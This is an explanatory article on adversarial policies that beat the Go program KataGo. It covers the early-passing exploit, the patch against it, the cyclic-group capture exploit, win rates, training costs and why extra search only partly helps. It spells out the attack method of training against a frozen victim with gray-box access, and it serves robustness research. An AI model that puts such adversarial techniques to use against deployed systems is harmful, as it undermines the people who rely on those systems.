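# Adversarial exploits of superhuman Go programs and what they imply for behavioural assurance

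## How Go programs work and how their strength is measured

KataGo is a computer program that plays Go, an ancient East Asian board game, far better than any human. David Wu released it as open-source software in 2019. Volunteers have kept training it since, and professionals and amateurs use it to analyse their games. From 2022 on, researchers trained much weaker programs that reliably beat it. Their results bear on behavioural assurance, in which trust in a system is based on its observed behaviour rather than on proof or knowledge of its internals.

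Programs overtook humans at Go quite suddenly. They had played at strong amateur level for years when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty crossings next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it with one move.

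A group's survival depends mostly on eyes, which are empty spaces that the group surrounds. A player normally may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, so the opponent can fill a one-point eye only when it is the group's last liberty and filling it captures the group. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent can never fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. A group without eyes can still survive by capturing the stones that surround it. The side with more liberties usually wins such a race, so strong players count them.

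A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every crossing it occupies or surrounds, and White receives compensation (komi), typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs cannot negotiate, so their matches use rules that score the board as it stands, except that stones trapped inside an opponent's group are removed if an algorithm can prove the group safe. Most rule sets also include a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position. To even the odds between players of unequal strength, the weaker player can take Black and start with, say, two to nine handicap stones already on the board.

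### Network, search and self-play

Game programs have long combined a search that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation that scores the positions it reaches. KataGo evaluates positions with a neural network that takes the board and recent moves as input and has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being a good one, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Researchers first attacked a version from June 2022 (the "2022 network"), which has about 47 million parameters.

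The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current board and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move *c* with the highest score on a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives as

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions already examined beyond *c*, *P(c)* is the policy's probability for *c*, *N(c)* is the number of earlier passes through *c*, and the sum is the total number of passes through all the alternatives. When the walk leaves the known tree, the search adds one new position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages along the path. After a set number of passes, the program generally plays the move with the most passes. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the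 program examines before a move. With one visit, the program does no search and plays straight from the policy.

*V(c)* is higher for moves that have looked good so far, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability but have had few passes. Suppose the search has made 100 passes. A move with probability one half and 50 passes has a bonus of 1.1 × 0.5 × 10 / 51, about 0.11. An untried move with probability one in a thousand has a bonus of 0.011, which reaches 0.11 only after 10,000 passes. In Wu's design, untried moves also usually start with a deduction of up to 0.2. A small search will therefore seldom try a move to which the network gives a very low probability. If the value output is wrong about a whole type of position, extra passes mostly add estimates with the same error to the average until the tree reaches positions that the network evaluates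 correctly.

The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays games against itself. KataGo began with random moves and no human games. The current network, aided by search, plays both sides. Training then adjusts the policy output towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value output towards the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search better, which yields better games to learn from. In Wu's first long run, a new candidate replaced the current network only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games. To turn up unexpected moves, Wu added random noise to the policy at the start of the deeper searches and varied the rules, the komi and the board size. Extra outputs that predict who will own each crossing speed up learning because their errors identify which part of the board the network misread. Even so, nearly every position in the training data comes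 from KataGo's games against itself.

That first run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips, about 513 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one such chip), and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting program surpassed ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook. The 2022 network took far more computing to train. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated at least 15,881 GPU-days, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later estimated 21,681. The two papers therefore give different percentages when they compare the computing used for the same attack with that used to train KataGo.

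### Ratings and the superhuman threshold

Go players and programs alike have Elo ratings. The system gives each player a number *R* and predicts results from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 76% of their games, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91%. KataGo's ratings come only from games between its own networks, so they "might still be mildly inflated", according to a caution on its training website. By mid-2026 the site listed about 95 million training games and 2.03 million rating games.

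Such ratings rank the networks but do not place them on the human scale. To do that, Wang and colleagues combined results from several programs. ELF OpenGo, using 80,000 visits per move, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. From this they inferred a win rate of at least 90% against the best living player, then rated 3845, and so a rating of at least 4245. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, and the best network in Wu's original paper was roughly as strong as that, which gives 4395. Cutting that network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points. The 2022 network without any search was another 823 points lower, based on its 27 wins in 3,200 games. This puts it at 2738, the level of a weak professional, and its rating rises quickly when search is added.

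| Player | Estimated Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no search | 2738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 8 visits | 3063 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 512 visits | 4500 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 network, 64 visits | 3951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Highest human rating up to May 2024 | 3877 | Tseng and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the 2022 network is superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues set the threshold at 64 for the December 2023 network. The exact thresholds are uncertain because a 20–0 record supports, at 95% confidence, only a win rate of at least about 83%, and using that figure would lower every estimate by roughly 120 points. This hardly matters at 512 visits, where the margin over the best human is more than 600 points. Rankings on KGS, a Go server, provide an independent check at the bottom of the scale, where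 a slightly older network without search ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player. The whole calculation also rests on a more basic assumption, that differences in strength add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

### Why researchers expected strength to bring robustness

An Elo rating measures average-case performance, or how well a system does in the situations it normally meets. Robustness concerns worst-case performance, or how well it does against the opponent or input most harmful to it. In many fields, a system can have good average-case performance but poor worst-case performance. For example, image classifiers that match people on ordinary photographs fail on photographs with tiny, carefully chosen changes.

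Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In self-play, the program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, so training should expose and remove its easy weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and that because Go is zero-sum, playing well does not conflict with resisting attack, whereas performing well can conflict with it in image recognition.

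A theorem also supports this hope. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play from 1951, each new strategy is the best possible reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Each of these strategies is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can push its expected result below the fair value of the game.

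Practical self-play trains against the latest version or a window of recent ones, and its replies are only approximately best. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show what can go wrong. Self-play assumes transitivity, they argue: a player that beats its predecessor should also beat its predecessor's predecessors. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. The payoffs to the player named on the left are:

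| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Non-transitivity means that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a program always plays rock, a successor trained to beat it will play paper, the next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each generation always beats the one before it, but after three generations training is back where it began. Fictitious play, which trains each new strategy against the average of all earlier ones, avoids this cycle because that average approaches one third of each move, which no strategy can exploit. In an even round-robin, all three strategies win as often as they lose and get the same Elo rating, so the Elo formula predicts an even contest between any two, although one always beats the other.

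An observer may not notice such a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would call paper the better strategy, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player that seems dominated could always belong to a cycle whose other members haven't been found yet. KataGo's developers know about the problem and draw their rating games from a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But all of those networks come from the same line of training or learned largely from its games.

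Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go resembles rock-paper-scissors mainly among mediocre players. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top, with skill along the axis and the amount of non-transitivity as the width. The top is broad in the middle, where styles counter one another, and narrows towards the best play, where skill alone decides. To show how broad the middle is, they prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Two players can spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board in an order that encodes a name of about 1,000 bits, look up in a prearranged table which of them is to win, and play accordingly. The table can hold any pattern of results, including a cycle. No one would use such absurd strategies, which fits the claim that cycles belong to the middle of the top.

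The evidence for the narrow part is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each game using standard search programs of varying depth, some of them set to lose on purpose, and measured the cycles at each level of skill. They found the spinning-top shape in all the real games they tried. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If it also holds for full-sized Go, KataGo sits near the tip and cycles pose little risk to it.

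That inference was weaker than it looked. The experiment's Go games were played on a 3×3 board. Neither the search programs nor the xiangqi players had trained to beat one particular opponent, so both samples lacked strategies of that kind. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a cluster of stronger strategies does at least as well as a cluster of weaker ones when each side may mix its members, but a single strong player can still lose to a single weak one. They also mention in passing that learning algorithms sometimes find very weak strategies that beat a given opponent, and cite the StarCraft program AlphaStar as an example.

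### Exploitability and three tests of robustness

Game theory has an exact measure of worst-case performance. The exploitability of a fixed player is how much more than the game's fair value the best possible opponent can win from it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a player π as

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

and average it over the two seats in the game. Here *v\** is the fair value, the result that perfect play guarantees, *b(π)* is the opponent that hurts π most, and *v(π, b(π))* is π's expected result against it. In rock-paper-scissors the fair value is 0. A player who always chooses rock gets −1 against paper and so has an exploitability of 1, while an even mixture has an exploitability of 0.

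Nobody can compute *b(π)* for Go, because that would require searching a game tree with around 10^170 decision points. Researchers instead train an adversary, a program that learns only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. The adversary can do no better than the best possible opponent, so its results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap colours, the fair value is 0.5, so an adversary that wins 90% of its games proves an exploitability of at least 0.4. If the adversary never wins, that doesn't show the victim is hard to exploit. In chess, the adversary trained by Timbers and colleagues found no way to beat the later versions of a program that itself could not beat the standard engine Stockfish above level 5. They attribute this to their method, because an adversary that never wins a game has no signal to learn from.

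Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is just as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues build on similar ideas with three definitions, which they wrote for Go but intend to apply more widely.

**Human robustness** means that nobody can induce the program to commit a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer may hand some of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program fails if that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer is needed because people could not be expected to guess when a superhuman program is about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's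 urge to capture stones that are already dead.

**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a given rate, while using no more search per move than the program does. Repeating the program's own training yields an equal, which wins half the games, so training an adversary to win half the time never requires more computation than training the program did. Here too, attacks can show only that robustness is low, which they do when an adversary trained with little computation succeeds. If an attack fails despite using a lot of computation, a better method might still have succeeded with little.

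**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which the program recovers when it gets more visits. Tseng and colleagues compare its results against an adversary with its results against a copy of itself held at a fixed number of visits. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the program has a weakness that more search does not readily overcome.

Like ratings, all three tests yield behavioural assurance, because they rest on games played. Go also has a small example of assurance by proof. The algorithm that clears stranded stones before scoring, which David Benson published in 1976, proves that certain groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. For groups that the algorithm cannot prove safe, KataGo's record of play is the evidence that it can tell living groups from dead ones.

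## The first exploit: making KataGo pass too early

The first adversary to beat KataGo reliably takes territory in one corner, scatters doomed stones across the rest of the board, and passes as soon as KataGo does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it against the 2022 network and described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), the first version of their 2023 paper. They do not claim that their method is a conceptual breakthrough, and much of it came from earlier attacks on other systems.

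### Earlier attacks

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the basic idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), where they trained adversaries against simulated robots. The adversaries only acted in the same environment as their victims, without tampering with what the victims saw, and often won by causing small changes in the victims' movements. But these victims were well below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill.

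Timbers and colleagues got closer in 2022, when they beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, at Go. They too put the victim's network inside the adversary's search. But the copy was proprietary and had never played KataGo or a human, so its strength was uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it from chains of results against other players, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman.

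*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan et al., 2022) showed that adding one or two irrelevant stones to a position could make KataGo choose moves that amateurs would know to be wrong. It did not show that an opponent could bring about such positions in a real game and win. A position of this kind also inspired the KataGo project. Michael Dennis, who worked on the project, built a board by hand on which Black wins by joining its columns of stones whenever White threatens to cut between them. When KataGo played both sides from there, it lost as Black 48% of the time.

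### How the attack works

The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary player who can only place stones or pass. The attacker also has gray-box access, which means they can run the victim's network on any position and read its output, but cannot see its weights, the numbers learned in training. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to inspect them, which makes the attack relevant to any program that an attacker can run a copy of.

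The victim is also frozen, so it cannot learn from its defeats. In a Reddit thread about the paper, started by the user xutw21, Gleave accepted that this is fair to criticise, since many real systems might adapt after being fooled.

A high win rate alone would not show an exploit, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore also tracks training time and looks for non-transitivity, meaning that the adversary beats KataGo but loses to some player that KataGo beats.

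Training follows KataGo's own procedure, except that the adversary plays against the victim instead of itself, a method called victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 network, and uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

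The search needed a bigger change. If the adversary used its own network for both sides' moves, as programs do in self-play, it would be predicting the victim's replies with a network that plays nothing like the victim. The authors' main variant, which they call A-MCTS-S (the last S stands for "sample"), puts the victim's network into the search tree. Where the adversary is to move, the walk down the tree chooses moves as KataGo's own search does. At a position *x* where the victim is to move, it draws the next move *c* at random from the victim's policy:

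$$c \sim P_{\text{victim}}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

If the victim's policy gives passing a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten walks through that position continue with a pass. When the search counts positions and averages their evaluations, it leaves out those where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended. This suits a network that never trained on such positions.

Ordinary search looks for the opponent's strongest reply and drops any plan that this reply refutes. The modified search keeps such a plan if this particular victim is unlikely to find the refutation.

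Sampling is very accurate for a victim that does not search, but it underestimates one that does, because search makes the victim play better than its policy alone. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, corrects this by running the victim's whole search at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. This takes a lot of computation. If the adversary uses 200 visits and the victim 64, and half the adversary's visits fall on the victim's turns, one move takes 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 network evaluations. The adversary was trained with sampling and used the recursive variant in some test games.

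The adversary starts from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights, and the authors also expected a random start to favour finding weaknesses over becoming a stronger Go player. But a random start risks leaving the adversary with nothing to learn from because it never wins, as happened to Timbers and colleagues in chess. KataGo's extra outputs help with this, since even a lost game shows which player ended up owning each point on the board.

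The adversary also trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could begin against an older, smaller one and move to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. It went through six networks, all playing without search, and finished with the 2022 network.

### A cheap adversary that beginners can beat

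Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or about twelve days on a single Nvidia A6000 card. That is an estimated 0.13% of the compute used to train the victim. The adversary played about 92,000 training games, compared with the victim's 57 million. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 network playing without search.

However, the adversary searched far more than its victim. In the sample games in *Pass attack*, published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, it used 600 visits a move while the victim used one. The test for training-compute robustness allows the adversary no more search than the victim, so this result would not count against KataGo.

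The adversary plays Go very badly. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at the game, beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict Wang's moves. The authors doubt that a better model of Wang would have helped it win, because he knew not to pass early. The adversary is also closely fitted to its victim. By the end of training, it won only about 22% of its games against the first network in the curriculum, which is weaker than the 2022 network.

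Even untrained scripts can beat these networks when the networks play without search. One script, which plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network. The first network in the curriculum lost every game to this script and to another that plays random legal moves anywhere. The scripts usually win only because of White's komi, whereas the trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

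The exploit depends on the victim doing little or no search. When the 2022 network used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%. The recursive variant raised it to 87.8%, but won only 8% of games when the victim used 16 visits, and the exploit no longer worked at 32 or more. Giving the sampling variant more visits did not help.

The 2022 version of the paper reported much better results, including a 54% win rate against 64 visits, a level it called near-superhuman. Wu could not reproduce them. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, Wu saw the bare network go wrong but could not get KataGo to pass with even a tiny amount of search, and thought a bug in its match-playing code quite plausible. For the revised paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches and obtained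 the lower figures above. The passing exploit therefore beats a program of professional strength but not a superhuman one.

### Scoring the final position

The games were scored under Tromp-Taylor rules, which Wu had also used to test KataGo against other programs. These rules score the board as it stands, without removing dead stones. An empty region counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, so a region that borders both colours counts for neither.

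In a sample of 250 games, the 2022 network passed and lost in 247. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. Games lasted 95 moves on average. After its last move, the network predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The table below scores an invented position with numbers close to these averages. The adversary plays Black and has 24 stones around its corner and 23 scattered through White's area.

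| | Adversary (Black) | KataGo (White) |
|---|---|---|
| Stones on the board | 47 | 47 |
| Empty crossings in regions bordering only that colour | 93 | 0 |
| Komi | – | 7.5 |
| **Tromp-Taylor score** | **140** | **54.5** |
| Score if the players first remove the 23 dead stones | 117 | 251.5 |

The 93 empty intersections in the corner border only black stones, so they count for Black. The other 174 form one large region that borders both colours because of the 23 black stones scattered in it, so White gets nothing for it. White therefore loses by 85.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules, although it would win by 134.5 between human players, who remove dead stones before scoring.

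White could have prevented this by playing on and capturing the scattered stones. The same rule applies to Black's territory. Gleave noted in the thread started by xutw21 that if there had been even one white stone in Black's corner, dead or alive, the corner would not have counted and White would have won by the komi.

The network was badly wrong about these positions. After its last move in each of the 250 games, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. Its score predictions were typically off by about 223 points. The adversary's much smaller network was typically off by less than 2 points, so a neural network can learn to predict the score in such positions. The authors suspect KataGo misjudged them because they were very unlike the positions in its self-play games.

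Search helps because the refutation is only two moves deep. If the search tries a pass for KataGo and then a pass for its opponent, it reaches the end of the game, where it uses the real score instead of the network's estimate. The search needs only a few visits to find this.

### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players thought that KataGo had won these games. They argued that the black stones were dead, so White was right to pass. One Reddit commenter, who gave their rank as 6-dan, a strong amateur grade, called the research worthless because nobody plays by these rules. Others objected that the researchers might have tested KataGo under rules it had not trained on, since Wu's 2019 paper describes training under Tromp-Taylor rules with an exception for stones trapped in safe territory.

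The researchers replied that KataGo receives the rules as part of its input and that they had scored the games with KataGo's own code, including the exception. The exception covers only territory that Benson's algorithm can prove safe. KataGo's territory in these games did not qualify, because Black could have captured the stones around it if White had kept passing. The adversary would therefore also have won under KataGo's training rules.

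The researchers had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass more readily as a courtesy to human opponents. One of them, a beginner, copied the adversary's strategy by hand and beat a KataGo bot on the KGS server by 18.5 points with the option on, but could not make the strategy work with it off.

This reply persuaded some of the critics. A commenter on LessWrong had argued that the attack worked only because of a mismatch in the rules. After studying the definition of safe territory, the commenter withdrew the claim and found it surprising that self-play had left such a weakness. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player who raised the same objection on Reddit, came to think the attack was more than an exploit of the rules, and later became a co-author of the paper.

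The absence of search is a more serious problem for the paper's original claims. KataGo's policy network suggests moves for a search to check, and critics said the attack had beaten the network without the search that guards against its mistakes. One critic suggested why self-play might have left the flaw in place. If the search spots and avoids a dangerous line during training, that line is never played, and the network never has to learn how to answer it.

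Gleave answered that the network is trained to imitate the search's choices, so it should also have learned the search's caution. Gleave added that some prominent systems, such as AlphaStar, play without search. That is a good reason to study networks without search, but it does not make the exploit a threat to KataGo as people normally use it, with search. Wu said KataGo normally uses about 1,500 visits for the self-play positions used in training, and millions in competitions.

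The exploit is also a poor test of human robustness, which means not making blunders that a person would avoid. Someone who knew how the computer would score the game would have played on, but one Reddit commenter admitted they might well have passed too.

### A rule against early passing

Wu asked in the same thread what would happen if KataGo's developers trained it on more of these positions and then froze it again. It might become broadly resistant, or it might gain only narrow protection that a slightly different adversary could get around.

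As a blunter remedy, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule against early passing into KataGo's code. After each search, the program removes passing from its options unless it has no legal moves left, or none outside its own safe territory. It identifies safe territory with Benson's algorithm, which KataGo already contained. The adversary then lost every game, 1,000 by one count in the paper and 1,600 by another, which confirms that KataGo had lost the earlier games because of early passing.

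The patch has two drawbacks. It raised the average game length against the adversary from 95 moves to 421, about twice as long as a typical professional game, because KataGo has to keep playing long after the result is clear. It also depends on an algorithm specific to Go, and developers in other fields may have nothing similar.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff that players call seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both sides should leave the area alone. A program that may not pass can run out of other useful moves and have to play there. In one position, the unpatched network passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to give up its stones and loses by 25.5. An adversary trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights revealed this weakness. It consistently set up such standoffs and beat the patched program, but lost to the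 unpatched one.

The patch was mainly a research tool. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* explains that the team wanted to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack, so they trained a new adversary against the patched program. Gleave and colleagues had done something similar with simulated robots in 2020. They retrained a victim against its adversary, then trained a new adversary that beat both the retrained victim and the original.

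The new curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a much weaker KataGo network than before. Once the adversary reached the 2022 network, the curriculum raised KataGo's search in steps from one visit to 131,072. From two visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving to the next stage. It could no longer win by getting KataGo to pass, and it learned instead to capture a group of stones that forms a closed loop.

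## The second exploit: capturing a group that forms a closed loop

The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large connected group that closes into a loop around some of the adversary's own stones, then surrounding this cyclic group from the outside and capturing it. The dispute over scoring rules does not arise here, because the captured stones leave the board during play and KataGo ends up far behind whichever rules are used.

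The researchers nearly missed this exploit. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the work for general readers, Gleave recalls that the team doubted its method could beat the patched program and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle chips, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

### One game, move by move

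Kellin Pelrine, who plays at 6-dan level, annotated a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo plays Black, using the patched 2022 network with 1,600 visits a move, far more than the roughly 128 it needs to be superhuman. The adversary, a version from late in training but not the final one, plays White with 600 visits.

White starts with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, puts its chance of winning above 90%. A strong human player would also have a large advantage from Black's position. On move 20, White begins a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, since Black controls the area around it. White plays its other moves mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps White later. Black is so strong in the centre that KataGo leaves a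 number of White's moves there unanswered.

On move 74, White starts an encirclement with the "dead" stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, Black's stones in the top left link up into a loop around White's small group, while more white stones slowly close in from outside and form a ring around the loop. This ring cuts the loop off from Black's other stones. To survive, the loop has to make two eyes, capture some of the white stones next to it, or break through the ring to join the rest of Black's position.

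Black can still do this until move 189, when one straightforward move would save the loop and win the game by a huge margin. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the loop can no longer escape. The game lasts another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

An amateur playing Black would notice the ring closing, count the loop's liberties, and play a move to make the group safe. Black's lead is easily large enough to allow this. Pelrine thinks any human of KataGo's usual strength would consider the saving moves trivial, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might find them. Tseng and colleagues likewise say it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack. KataGo therefore clearly fails the test of human robustness here. Wu suspects that the network overcounts the liberties of large loops. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimates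 that vulnerable loops arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

### KataGo's estimates of its own chances

In the games it loses this way, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with those from ordinary self-play games. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per estimate, its errors stayed well above the self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end, and by then the adversary had often already captured the loop.

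Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* includes a second game, in which the unpatched network plays White with 4,096 visits:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | (the adversary captures the loop) |

These swings came during a ko fight. In a ko, the two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so under the rules a player must play elsewhere before recapturing, and the result can depend on who has more threats to make. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

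Someone watching only KataGo's win estimate would therefore usually see no reason to step in until it was too late. The estimate usually collapses one move before the capture, but in most of the games that the researchers measured, the last chance to save the loop had passed at least three moves earlier.

### Win rates

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all of the following matches, which Wang and colleagues played against the 2022 network:

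| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched network matter because the patch against early passing had introduced a weakness of its own. The adversary did at least as well without the patch, so it wasn't exploiting that weakness. The researchers also verified that it never won by getting KataGo to pass early. The patch had not made KataGo much weaker, either. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

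The two matches at the highest search levels had only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's true win rate is about 69% to 91% in the match it won 41 times, and about 58% to 84% in the one it won 36 times. The difference between those two results could be chance, but the fall from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million is too large to be chance. At ten million visits, the opponent had more than 16,000 times as many visits as the adversary's 600, and the adversary still won most of the games.

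The adversary tends to win or lose heavily, because it either captures a very large group or has given up most of the board for nothing. In the sample games that FAR AI published from the match at ten million visits, its six wins were by 89.5 to 167.5 points and its two losses by 127.5 and 282.5. In tests on smaller boards, it built loops and won games only when the board was at least 12 by 12.

### What the adversary cost to train

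Training took about 2,223 GPU-days, 109 times as many as for the passing adversary. That is 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for the 2022 network, or about 10% of the higher estimate by Tseng and colleagues. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. Its games took a lot of compute because the compute needed to generate a game rises in proportion to the victim's visits, and the victim searched heavily towards the end of the curriculum.

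Much of that spending added little at 4,096 visits, as the results of earlier versions against the patched network show:

| GPU-days of training | Share of the 2022 network's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

These figures are directly relevant to training-compute robustness, since the adversary used less search than its victim. It was winning well over half its games after training with less than a twentieth of the compute used to train KataGo.

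### How the attack developed during training

An expert on the team reviewed sample games from throughout training. Early on, the adversary beat weak networks, but the expert could see no consistent method. About 40% of the way through training, it regularly beat the 2022 network, playing without search, by attacking a large group that was short of liberties. It surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, then lose the whole group on the next move. The target was usually not a loop, and KataGo with 4,096 visits still won nearly every game.

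Halfway through training, the adversary was mostly attacking loops, but it still struggled when KataGo used search. The expert thinks KataGo's mistake came too close to the capture, so a modest search could reveal the danger in time. To measure this, the researchers found the last move with which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the capture. Attacks that beat KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves. The adversary learned to produce such gaps consistently only near the end of training.

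One early network in the curriculum became harder to beat as the attack improved, although it is much weaker than the 2022 network. The expert doubts that it detected the danger any better. When far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

### Why more search helps KataGo only partly

The refutation of the passing exploit was only two moves deep, but a loop may be several moves from capture when KataGo makes its fatal mistake. Until the search reaches the capture, most of the evaluations it averages still count the loop as safe.

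A falling win rate does not by itself show that search helps KataGo judge these positions better. KataGo might simply build fewer loops when it searches more, or become harder for the adversary to predict. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues took ten fixed positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. They then gave KataGo more search and checked which move it ranked first:

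| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore improves KataGo's judgement, at least in these ten positions, which the researchers had picked because the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. But that version of the adversary had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against far more search and set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier version at 1,600 visits.

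A harder test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. The researchers gave it a billion visits to find a winning move in each, roughly a hundred times the number used in typical computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

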